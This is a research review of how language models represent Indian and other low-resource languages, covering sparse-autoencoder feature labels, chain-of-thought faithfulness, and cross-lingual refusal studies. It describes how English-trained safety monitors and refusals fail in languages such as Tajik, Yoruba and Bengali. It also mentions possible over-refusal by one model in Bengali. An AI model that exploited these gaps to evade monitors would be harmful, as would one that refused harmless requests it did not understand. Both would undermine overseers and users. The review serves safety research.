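*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how models represent Indian languages, covering Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. The researchers, several of them at AI4Bharat, applied the logit lens to versions of Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral with up to 13 billion parameters. They tested whether the model forms a word in Latin letters before writing it in the language's own script, a step not considered in the experiments on Chinese.

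Researchers often found parts of a word in Latin letters inside the model before the word appeared in its native script. When Llama-2 7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of *darwaza* in Latin letters appeared between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari. The Latin pieces appeared only intermittently, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them at every step. When the researchers asked for the answer in Latin letters, the word usually emerged one or two layers earlier than in native script.

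These romanised pieces are hard to explain as English, since *darwaza* is a Hindi word. They suggest that these models' bias is partly towards the Latin alphabet. The tokenizer may also explain them, because the logit lens can only show tokens in the vocabulary. If few of those tokens are in Indian scripts, the lens has few other ways to display a Hindi word.

Saji and colleagues also copied vectors between prompts and found that the models encode a word's meaning similarly in native script and Latin letters. But *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that Verma and colleagues found in 2026 that romanising a language activates a largely different set of the features associated with that language. Both findings could be right if the script changes which features identify the language but not how the model encodes meaning. Developers of Hindi safety tools should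 still test them separately on romanised messages.

Qian and Scherrer's study includes Hindi, Kashmiri and Nepali, but the sequence they found does not hold for Kashmiri. When Gemma-3-4B wrote Kashmiri, the language switched and the content arrived at the same layer. Vectors from the right sentence, the wrong sentence and the average all took effect at layer 17. Gemma could barely write Kashmiri even before the researchers changed anything. A language detector labelled 91.8% of its unaltered translations from English into Kashmiri as Hindi. The detector may confuse related languages, and the test used Kashmiri in Devanagari, although many people write it in a Perso-Arabic script. But the translations also scored very badly for quality.

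That case is a reason to be cautious about applying the shared-concept results to low-resource languages. Most of the evidence comes from English, Chinese and large European languages. Together, *RomanLens* and *Language Defaults Before Content* cover seven of India's 22 scheduled languages, and Kashmiri is the only one of these that the models could hardly write. A model needs enough training text in a language to connect its words to the shared concepts, and nobody has established how much is enough for Bodo or Santali.

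The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. None of the studies tested Sarvam 105B or Param2, although anyone can download both. Param2 would be a useful test of whether the lean towards English depends on the training data, because English was still its main language but made up a much smaller share of the text than in Llama-2. If it does, Param2's middle layers should still favour English, but less strongly.

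The tasks also differ greatly from how people use an assistant. In many of the experiments, the model produces one word or translates one sentence, and none tracks a code-mixed question through a long conversation.

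## Whether interpretability tools work outside English

Even if a model uses the same concept of poison in Hindi and English, researchers need a tool that can find it in both. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into features. People usually rely on a feature's label, a short description that another model wrote. A simpler approach is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

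### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. An SAE looks for cleaner units. It takes the vector *h* that a model computes for one token at one layer and converts it into a much longer list of numbers, *a*, with one number per feature:

*a* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

Training sets *W* and *b*, and σ turns small results into zero. Some SAEs have a threshold for each feature and zero any number below it, while others keep only the largest few numbers. A feature is active if its number isn't zero. One public SAE has about 131,000 features per layer and allows at most 32 to be active for each token.

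The SAE then rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

*ĥ* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ + *c*

Each *d* is one feature's direction in the model's internal space, and *c* is a constant. For the farmer's question about rat poison, the sum might be four times a "poison" direction, twice a "rodents" direction, and a small multiple of a "quantities" direction.

Developers train the SAE on sample text to bring *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping few features active. Because the number of features is limited, training favours patterns that are common in the sample.

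The vector an SAE rebuilds never exactly matches the original. Qian and Scherrer measure its fidelity as 1 − ‖*ĥ* − *h*‖/‖*h*‖, so if the error is 30% as long as the original vector, fidelity is 0.7. Researchers cannot detect anything in the missing part by studying features. They can calculate fidelity for any language without labels or annotators, so it is an easy first check before using an SAE on Odia.

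### How features get their labels

To label a feature, developers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They then ask a language model what these passages have in common and use its answer, such as "Olympic athletes", as the label.

A useful label should also predict what the feature does on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, uses this as the test of whether a feature is interpretable. Developers can give the label to another model and ask it which new passages will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy is typically 70–80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

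For features that respond mainly to one language, the labels were right 85% of the time when they predicted that a passage would activate the feature. But they identified only 64% of the passages that did activate it, so they tended to describe only part of the feature's behaviour.

A feature's label can also leave out the language the feature responds to. Two features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, are active mainly for English. One is labeled as conversational and narrative fragments, and the other as numbers, dates and names in factual writing. Neither label mentions English, presumably because the model that wrote the labels was given only English passages, with no other language for comparison.

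### The languages behind public SAEs

Training an SAE takes computing power and access to the model's weights, so most researchers download a ready-made set:

| SAEs | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Mainly English |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Skewed towards English |
| EleutherAI's SAEs | Llama 3.2 1B | A multilingual web collection |
| SAEs from *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Wikipedia in 21 languages, including Hindi |

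Researchers then look up the labels in a directory such as Neuronpedia. For Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's larger open models, Neuronpedia has labels at four of its 62 layers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet or Google's Gemini Flash Lite generated these labels in English.

### A test of feature labels in Serbian

Karne tested whether these labels hold in other languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert between the two without loss, so a researcher can change the script without changing the wording or meaning.

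Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, an extended version of the FLORES-200 translation set, in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Each version of a sentence had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, accepting 96.0% of the English ones but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones unchanged and correcting the rest.

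Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and used Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to list the features active on the last token of each. He compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. An index of 1 means the lists are identical. If two texts each activate 15 features and share 8, they activate 22 different features in total (15 + 15 − 8), so the index is 8/22, or about 0.36.

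| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and its English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

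With 15 active features per text, an overlap of 0.39 would mean about 8 shared features, and 0.13 would mean 3 or 4. The extra overlap must come from the meaning, since the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have little else in common. Overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. These results are further evidence that models share concepts across languages.

Karne then tested individual labels. He chose features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose label described a topic and not a language or writing style. If the label is right, the feature should also be active for the same sentence in Serbian. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which it wasn't:

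| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English and twice the rate for Russian. At layer 16, the Serbian rate was only 1.4 times the English rate. The choice of layer matters a great deal when using a feature across languages.

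One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", missed a sentence about infectious diseases in Latin script but was active for it in Cyrillic.

### Why the label gives no warning

The labelling model receives only passages that strongly activated the feature. These never include Serbian sentences that should have activated it but failed to, so the label describes the topic without showing that the feature misses some Serbian text. A better labeller wouldn't solve this. Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's labels led to almost the same difference between the two Serbian scripts, and a manual check found the labels largely accurate for the passages they were based on.

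This matters for safety because a company might use a feature labelled "poison" or "violent content" to trigger an alarm. A monitor that looked reliable when tested in English could still miss many of the same messages in another language. Karne suggests that developers could reduce this risk by drawing example passages from several languages, or by marking features that respond differently to translations of the same text, but did not test either method.

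However, Karne points out that the comparison with English overstates the problem. He selected features because they were active for the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of those same sentences, which gave them an advantage over the Serbian versions. The cross-language miss rates are therefore upper bounds.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because Karne used neither to select features. The miss rate was the same in both scripts at layer 16, but at layer 53 it was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin. I think this is the study's most convincing result, although the difference is much smaller than the fourfold one.

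Karne's explanation is that features work best for the kinds of text a model saw most in training. English makes up roughly 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. An older estimate puts about 70% of Serbian web text in Latin letters rather than Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer. With only four forms of text, this is suggestive at best, but if the pattern holds, features would probably also work poorly for languages with little text online, such as Bodo or Santali.

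A missed feature also doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept, because a more general feature, such as one for sport, may have been active in place of "Olympic athletes". Karne looked only at the last token, and a monitor that checked every token might have more chances to detect the topic. Serbian is closely related to Russian, so the results may not apply to Tamil.

### Romanised Hindi

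Karne found that script matters little to which features are active, with an overlap of 0.73. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used software to romanise text in several languages, including Hindi, and compared which neurons and SAE features responded to each version. The overlap between native-script and romanised text was typically below 0.3, and between romanised text and English it was close to zero.

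The results probably differ mainly because the studies counted different features. Karne counted every active feature, including those for topics. Verma and colleagues counted only neurons and features that respond much more to some languages than to others, and these could depend on the alphabet even if features for topics don't.

An experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this explanation. While a small Llama model processed Hindi, they replaced the activity of selected neurons with their average activity on English text. When they did this to neurons that respond to Hindi in both scripts, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 5%. When they replaced the activity of neurons that respond only to Devanagari, the model switched to writing fluent English.

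The separation between scripts persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even though these could translate romanised text fairly well. It also extends beyond the first layers, where the tokens differ. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found that simple classifiers could hardly tell native from romanised text in a model's early layers but could do so almost perfectly in later ones. The script gap Karne found also grew with depth. A tool that reads a late layer therefore needs more testing on romanised text than one that reads a middle layer.

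Karne objects that romanised text is an artificial form that models rarely encounter. This is a fair criticism of the software's output, which spells every word consistently and, in one version, marks long vowels with accents. But people in India routinely write Hindi in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, and none of these studies tested messages written that way.

Comparing Hindi with Urdu is less controlled than comparing Serbian in its two scripts. Hindi and Urdu are similar in speech but written differently, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that their vocabularies also differ and that software can't convert one script cleanly into the other. Researchers could learn more by collecting real romanised Hindi messages and asking the senders to retype them in Devanagari.

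### Features for a language itself

Some features respond to a language rather than a topic. Andrylie and colleagues looked for them in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages, of which Hindi was the only Indian one. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least 98% of one language's examples and less than half as often in every other language.

Of about two million features, 540 met this standard, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language. Counting them identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program.

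These features could help a company check whether a model recognises a message as Hindi, but not whether the model's "poison" feature works in Hindi, which matters more for a safety monitor.

### SAEs trained on several languages

If an English-only sample produces features that work best in English, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on more languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tests this fairly directly by comparing SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages with SAEs trained on English Wikipedia alone, using the same settings and quantity of text.

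For the comparison, they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B a translation task in one language and used the SAE to push the output into a different one. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of outputs in the intended language, and the number after it is the COMET score, an automatic measure of translation quality where higher is better.

| Model and layer | Multilingual SAE | English-only SAE | Public SAE |
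|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 54.4 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | 24.3 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 58.2 / 66.3 | 62.1 / 60.4 | 0.5 / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 57.0 / 73.3 | 60.9 / 71.6 | 0.1 / 2.7 |

At these layers, multilingual training improved translation quality by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The share of output in the right language rose slightly for Gemma but fell by about 4 percentage points for Llama. In a summarisation test with five target languages, including Hindi, the multilingual SAE was 7 points better than the English-only one at layer 13 of Llama but 14 points worse at layer 15. The paper's claim that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both measures is therefore too strong.

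The very poor results of the public Llama SAEs probably had more to do with the SAEs' design and training settings than with the languages in their training text. The researchers partly blame text skewed towards English, but their own SAEs, trained only on English, did far better on the same model.

A larger training run might show a bigger benefit. The researchers assembled 2.1 billion tokens for each set, but the training settings they list would use only about 123 million per SAE. An equal split among 21 languages would leave less than 6 million tokens for Hindi.

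The test also measures control over the output language, but a safety team is more likely to need features that detect a topic. Someone would have to repeat Karne's miss-rate test on these SAEs to find out whether multilingual training helps with topic detection. The SAEs are free to download, so the experiment would be fairly cheap.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes no special software, which makes it attractive for monitoring. It is only useful if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could instead write a plausible justification for an answer it had already computed.

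Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, asked whether faithfulness differs between languages. They gave four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, of which only Bengali is Indian. Half the subjects mainly require knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and the other half, logic and mathematics, mainly require reasoning.

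After a model had answered, the researchers changed its written reasoning and measured how much less probable the original answer became. They made four kinds of change:

- keeping only the first third of the reasoning
- replacing every character with a dot
- replacing one word with its opposite
- paraphrasing the first three quarters and letting the model finish

If changing the reasoning hardly changes the answer's probability, the model didn't depend on that reasoning. The main measure is log *p* − log *p*′, where *p* and *p*′ are the answer's probabilities before and after the change. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives log 0.9 − log 0.3, or about 1.1.

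On knowledge questions, models depended more on their reasoning in languages with less available text. A one-word mistake in the reasoning noticeably lowered the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The average effect grew by 0.16 for every tenfold reduction in available text. On reasoning questions, the average effect hardly changed with the amount of text.

Resck and colleagues explain this with the "reliance hypothesis". If a model can recall a fact in English, it can answer from that fact despite a mistake in its reasoning. In Yoruba, where it can recall fewer facts, its answer has to depend on the reasoning, including any mistakes. A mathematics problem has to be worked out in any language, so the amount of training text in the language should matter less. The results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. Models were less confident in the languages where they relied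 more on reasoning, as expected under the hypothesis. Within a single language, however, their less confident answers depended no more on the reasoning than their other answers did.

The pattern also depends on how the reasoning is changed. When the researchers kept only the first third of it, they found no clear trend on knowledge questions, but on reasoning questions the models depended on the reasoning more in languages with more text.

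The quality of the data fell along with the amount of text:

| Language | Tokens in a large web collection | Usable answers | Correct, of those usable | Edits that changed only one word, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 97% | 67% | 67% |
| Bengali | 9.5 billion | 77% | 44% | 49% |
| Swahili | 31 million | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 43,000 | 35% | 31% | 56% |

Many of the Bengali edits changed more than one word, which would make the reasoning look more influential than it was. When Resck and colleagues counted only the correct one-word edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Replacing the reasoning with dots, which requires no editing model, gave a more robust result that was significant in 19 of 21 checks.

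The evidence for India is thin. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in the amount of text, while the amount for Bengali is much closer to that for English. On the trend line, the effect in Bengali is only about 0.4 larger than in English, compared with about 1.3 larger for Yoruba. Larger models that can recall more facts in Bengali might show no difference between Bengali and English.

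Resck and colleagues conclude that monitoring written reasoning may be most informative in the languages where researchers have checked it least. That is hopeful, but monitoring requires more than reasoning that drives the answer. In Yoruba, the models' accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their reasoning often led to a wrong answer. Reasoning can also drive an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. Onyame and colleagues, cited by Resck and colleagues, inserted misleading hints into questions and found that models in many languages almost never mentioned them.

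A monitor also needs a standard for good reasoning, and one based on English may be wrong for other languages. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) studied mathematical reasoning in ten languages, including Bengali and Telugu. They measured 16 properties, such as how closely the reasoning resembled the English version and how often the model checked its own work. Most of these properties were associated with more correct answers, but the association varied a lot in strength between languages and sometimes reversed. A monitor that flags any departure from English-style reasoning could therefore raise false alarms.

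### Tools available for Indian languages

Hindi has the most tools of any Indian language, and even its coverage is patchy:

| Tool or test | Indian languages | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained partly on the language | Hindi | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Features specific to the language | Hindi | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Logit lens, which reads words from middle layers | Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam | Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models |
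| Tests of whether written reasoning affects the answer | Bengali | Four small open models |
| Analysis of what makes written reasoning succeed | Bengali, Telugu | Four small Qwen-based models |
| Tests of feature labels | None | None |

Ki and colleagues also trained SAEs on Bengali and Telugu, but they used numerical summaries of the models' written reasoning instead of the models' internal activity. The resulting features describe the text, so they can't show whether a model left something out of its written reasoning. Indic-TunedLens, which researchers built for Sarvam-1, reads internal activity, but only as predicted words. There appears to be no public set of SAEs made for Indian languages, Sarvam 105B or Param2.

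Testing existing labels in Hindi would be much easier than training new SAEs. The SAEs and labels for Gemma-3-27B are public, and professional translations of the FLORES sentences exist in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and several other Indian languages. The main new cost would be paying native speakers to check the paraphrases. Karne paid two speakers per language $125 to $200 each, so the checking would cost $250 to $400 for each Indian language.

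## Whether safety training carries over from English

Developers use mainly English examples to teach most models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can test whether a model also refuses in Bengali or Tajik by sending it the same requests in each language and grading the replies. In 2023 and 2024, such tests generally showed that models refused less often in low-resource languages than in English. Results from 2026 are more mixed. Some commercial models failed most often in English, while one open model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests in Tajik.

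### Reasons for an unsafe answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant in Bhojpuri how much rat poison would kill a person. The model refuses the English version of this question but answers the Bhojpuri one. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model doesn't recognise the harm. It has seen so little Bhojpuri that it takes the question to be about killing rats.
- The model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, because safety training connected harmful requests to refusals only in English.
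- The translation changed the request. Whoever put the test question into Bhojpuri lost the word "person", so the model gave a sensible answer to a harmless question.

Fixing the first problem takes more Bhojpuri text, fixing the second takes examples of refusals in Bhojpuri, and fixing the third takes a better translator. A developer can't determine which of these to pay for from a failure rate alone.

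Poor comprehension can distort the results in either direction. A model that can't read Bhojpuri may reply with nonsense, which counts as a failure if the test measures refusals and as a success if it measures dangerous advice. The model may also refuse simply because it doesn't understand the request, in which case it would probably refuse the farmer's harmless question about rats too.

English safety training could plausibly carry over to other languages because models share many concepts across languages. The training changes the model's parameters so that internal activity typical of harmful requests leads to a refusal. If a Hindi request produces similar activity in the middle layers, it should also lead to a refusal, which the later layers write in Hindi. The refusal may not follow for a Bhojpuri request that produces weaker or different activity.

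### A formula for separating the causes

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes statistically. They used the 315 requests in MultiJail, in English and nine other languages, of which Bengali is the only Indian one. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million replies.

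GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, graded each reply from 1 (step-by-step harmful instructions) to 5 (a clear refusal). The researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe and left out the 0.7% of replies that were missing or incoherent.

They analysed the grades with item response theory, a method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "student" is a model configuration, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

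*P*(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

In this formula σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%.

| Term | Meaning | In English |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | How safely the configuration responds in general | Estimated |
| *δ* | How much more or less safely it responds in this language | 0 |
| *β* | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Estimated |
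| *γ* | Difficulty the language adds to every prompt, for every configuration | 0 |
| *τ* | Extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language | 0 |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Estimated |

In an invented example, a prompt has *α* = 1.5 and *β* = −1.5, which makes it fairly easy to refuse, and a configuration has *θ* = 0.9. In English the sum is 1.5 × (0.9 + 1.5) = 3.6, so the probability of a safe reply is 97.3%. If *γ* is 0.3, *τ* is 0.6 and *δ* is 0 in Bengali, the sum falls to 1.5 × (0.9 + 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.6) = 2.25 and the probability to 90.5%, which makes unsafe replies about three and a half times as common. With *γ* alone the probability would be 95.9%, so most of the drop comes from *τ*, which is specific to this prompt.

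The terms don't exactly match the three explanations. A high *τ* could mean that the translator changed the request or that models fail to detect the harm in it, and only someone who reads the Bengali can tell which.

Separating *γ* from *τ* also requires an assumption. If a Bengali prompt gets many unsafe replies, the data don't show how much of that is due to Bengali in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that *τ* was close to zero for those. In simulations, this selection worked well when some prompts were harder than expected in translation and others were easier. When half of all prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. The raw failure rates are more reliable because they don't depend on this assumption.

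### Models that fail most often in English

English had the highest rate of unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations:

| Model family | Unsafe replies, all ten languages together | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

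The number 22 makes the pattern look more widespread than it is, because different settings of one model behave much alike. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. DeepSeek's model gave so few unsafe replies that how its languages rank matters little in practice.

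Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues used another model to flag replies that showed signs of incomprehension, such as being in an unrelated language. It flagged 2.2% of replies across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding those replies raised the failure rates slightly, to 12.5% in Bengali, 15.0% in Swahili and 16.1% in Javanese, still well below the 22.3% for English.

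That rules out the simplest kind of incomprehension but not all of it. The checking model was told to treat any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that half understood a request and refused out of caution would pass. Nearly all the prompts are also meant to be harmful, so a model that refused everything in Bengali would get a perfect score whether or not it understood them.

Some of the prompts are harmless, apparently by accident, such as one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check whether Grok refused these 45 more often in Bengali than in English. If it did, part of its better Bengali score would come from over-refusal.

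The pattern also depends on the choice of prompts. On XSafety, another collection, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations left it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the reversal isn't confined to Grok. It also means that a developer can't check once whether a model is "safer in English" and rely on the answer for every kind of request.

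Nobody has explained why these models did worst in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Alternatively, a model trained to be very obliging in English may be less obliging in Bengali, whether or not the request is harmful. The 45 harmless prompts would help test that idea too.

The ten repetitions also showed that replies to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages than in English, so a model might refuse a Javanese request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A tester who sends each request once could easily miss this.

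### Mistranslated requests

People translated MultiJail's prompts, but native speakers who rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions found 40 poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. Only 43% of the replies counted as safe, although the mistranslated question was harmless. A question about selling drugs to children used the ordinary word for medicine, the same ambiguity that makes *dawa* a problem for Hindi filters.

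Across the whole collection, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Most translations were good enough that small differences in quality hardly affected the replies. Bad translation therefore explains some of the most extreme results but not the general pattern.

Translation errors can still matter a great deal for a safe model. A failure rate of 3% is about nine of the 315 prompts, so a handful of broken translations could decide whether Bengali looks better or worse than English. These errors can also distort findings about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the gaps were largest for theft, but seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study came from a single question about a car, asked in different languages.

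An accurately translated prompt can also be less relevant in another culture. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. One asked in Bengali for a politician's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is.

### An open model in lower-resource languages

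Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, in languages with much less text than most of those in MultiJail. Its behaviour got worse roughly in step with the resource classes that Joshi and colleagues devised:

| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests the model complied with | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
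| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The separation score measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are inside the model. For each request, *a* is its average distance from other requests of the same kind, and *b* is its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all requests. A score of 1 means two tight, distant groups, and 0 means the groups overlap. If a harmful request is on average 9 units from other harmful requests and 10 from harmless ones, its score is 0.1.

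The low scores suggest that failure to recognise harm is a large part of the problem in Bashkir and Tajik. They could also mean that the model understands little of either language and so would mix up requests of every kind. Ivanova measured the scores at one layer, chosen because it worked well for English. In Bashkir, the difference between harmful and harmless requests most resembled the English one several layers later, so the scores may miss some of the distinction.

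Safety training doesn't necessarily carry over to a language because it is closely related to a well-supported one. Tajik is close enough to Persian for speakers to understand much of each other's speech, but it uses a different script, Cyrillic, and the model refused almost nothing in Tajik. The model did far better in Belarusian, which is close to Russian and shares its script. Bhojpuri shares a script with Hindi, so Belarusian may be the better comparison, but two cases aren't enough to predict how any model will behave in Bhojpuri.

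Ivanova's work extends an earlier study with more models and mostly larger languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages to three open models. The percentages they complied with included:

| Model | English | Spanish | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |
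| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

In all three models, safety training in English carried over well to Spanish but poorly to Yoruba. Gemma, the safest in English, still complied with more than half of the Yoruba requests. Factors other than the amount of text also matter, since Llama did much worse in Korean than in Thai, although Korean is in a higher resource class.

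Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. The difference between harmful and harmless requests pointed in roughly the same direction in most of the languages they tested, but the two groups often overlapped more outside English. A model may therefore distinguish them in Korean the same way it does in English, but too weakly to trigger a refusal every time. This explanation falls between the first two.

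### What the judge read

Both studies used WildGuard, a classifier trained on English, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English before running WildGuard on them. Ivanova followed their procedure for judging safety but doesn't state whether that included translating the replies.

The missing detail matters because both studies count a reply as compliance unless WildGuard labels it a refusal. If WildGuard was given the Tajik replies untranslated, it could have mislabeled polite refusals as compliance. Translating the replies first avoids this problem, but a garbled reply would still count as compliance if it contained no refusal.

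For Belarusian, Ivanova also gives an attack success rate of 16%, well below the compliance rate of 24.7%, presumably because some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. So the 92.0% for Tajik is best read as the share of replies that WildGuard didn't recognise as refusals. The share that would have helped someone do harm is probably lower, perhaps much lower if the model's Tajik is poor.

A judging error is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Yoruba's rates were also high in the earlier study, in which WildGuard classified English translations.

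### Recognition without refusal in four African languages

The second explanation, that a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, is harder to test because it requires evidence of what the model recognised. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil et al., 2026) looks for such evidence in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its requests come from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that models should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, then wrote a second version of each in more natural local terms.

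The researchers recorded the activity of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they calculated a vector *r*, the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference was present in, for example, Twi:

retained share = 100 × (*r*_English · *r*_Twi) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. In an invented model with two numbers per vector, suppose the English difference is (4, 0) and the Twi difference is (1, 3). The retained share is 100 × 4/16, or 25%. The model separates harmful from harmless requests in Twi almost as widely as in English, but mostly in a direction that English refusals don't use. A negative share would mean the Twi difference points partly opposite to the English one.

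For the direct translations, the retained shares at layer 16 were:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Rewriting the requests in local terms usually changed the share by only a few percentage points. The one large increase, for Swahili in Llama, can't be due to Swahili alone, because the share for Swahili fell in the other two models.

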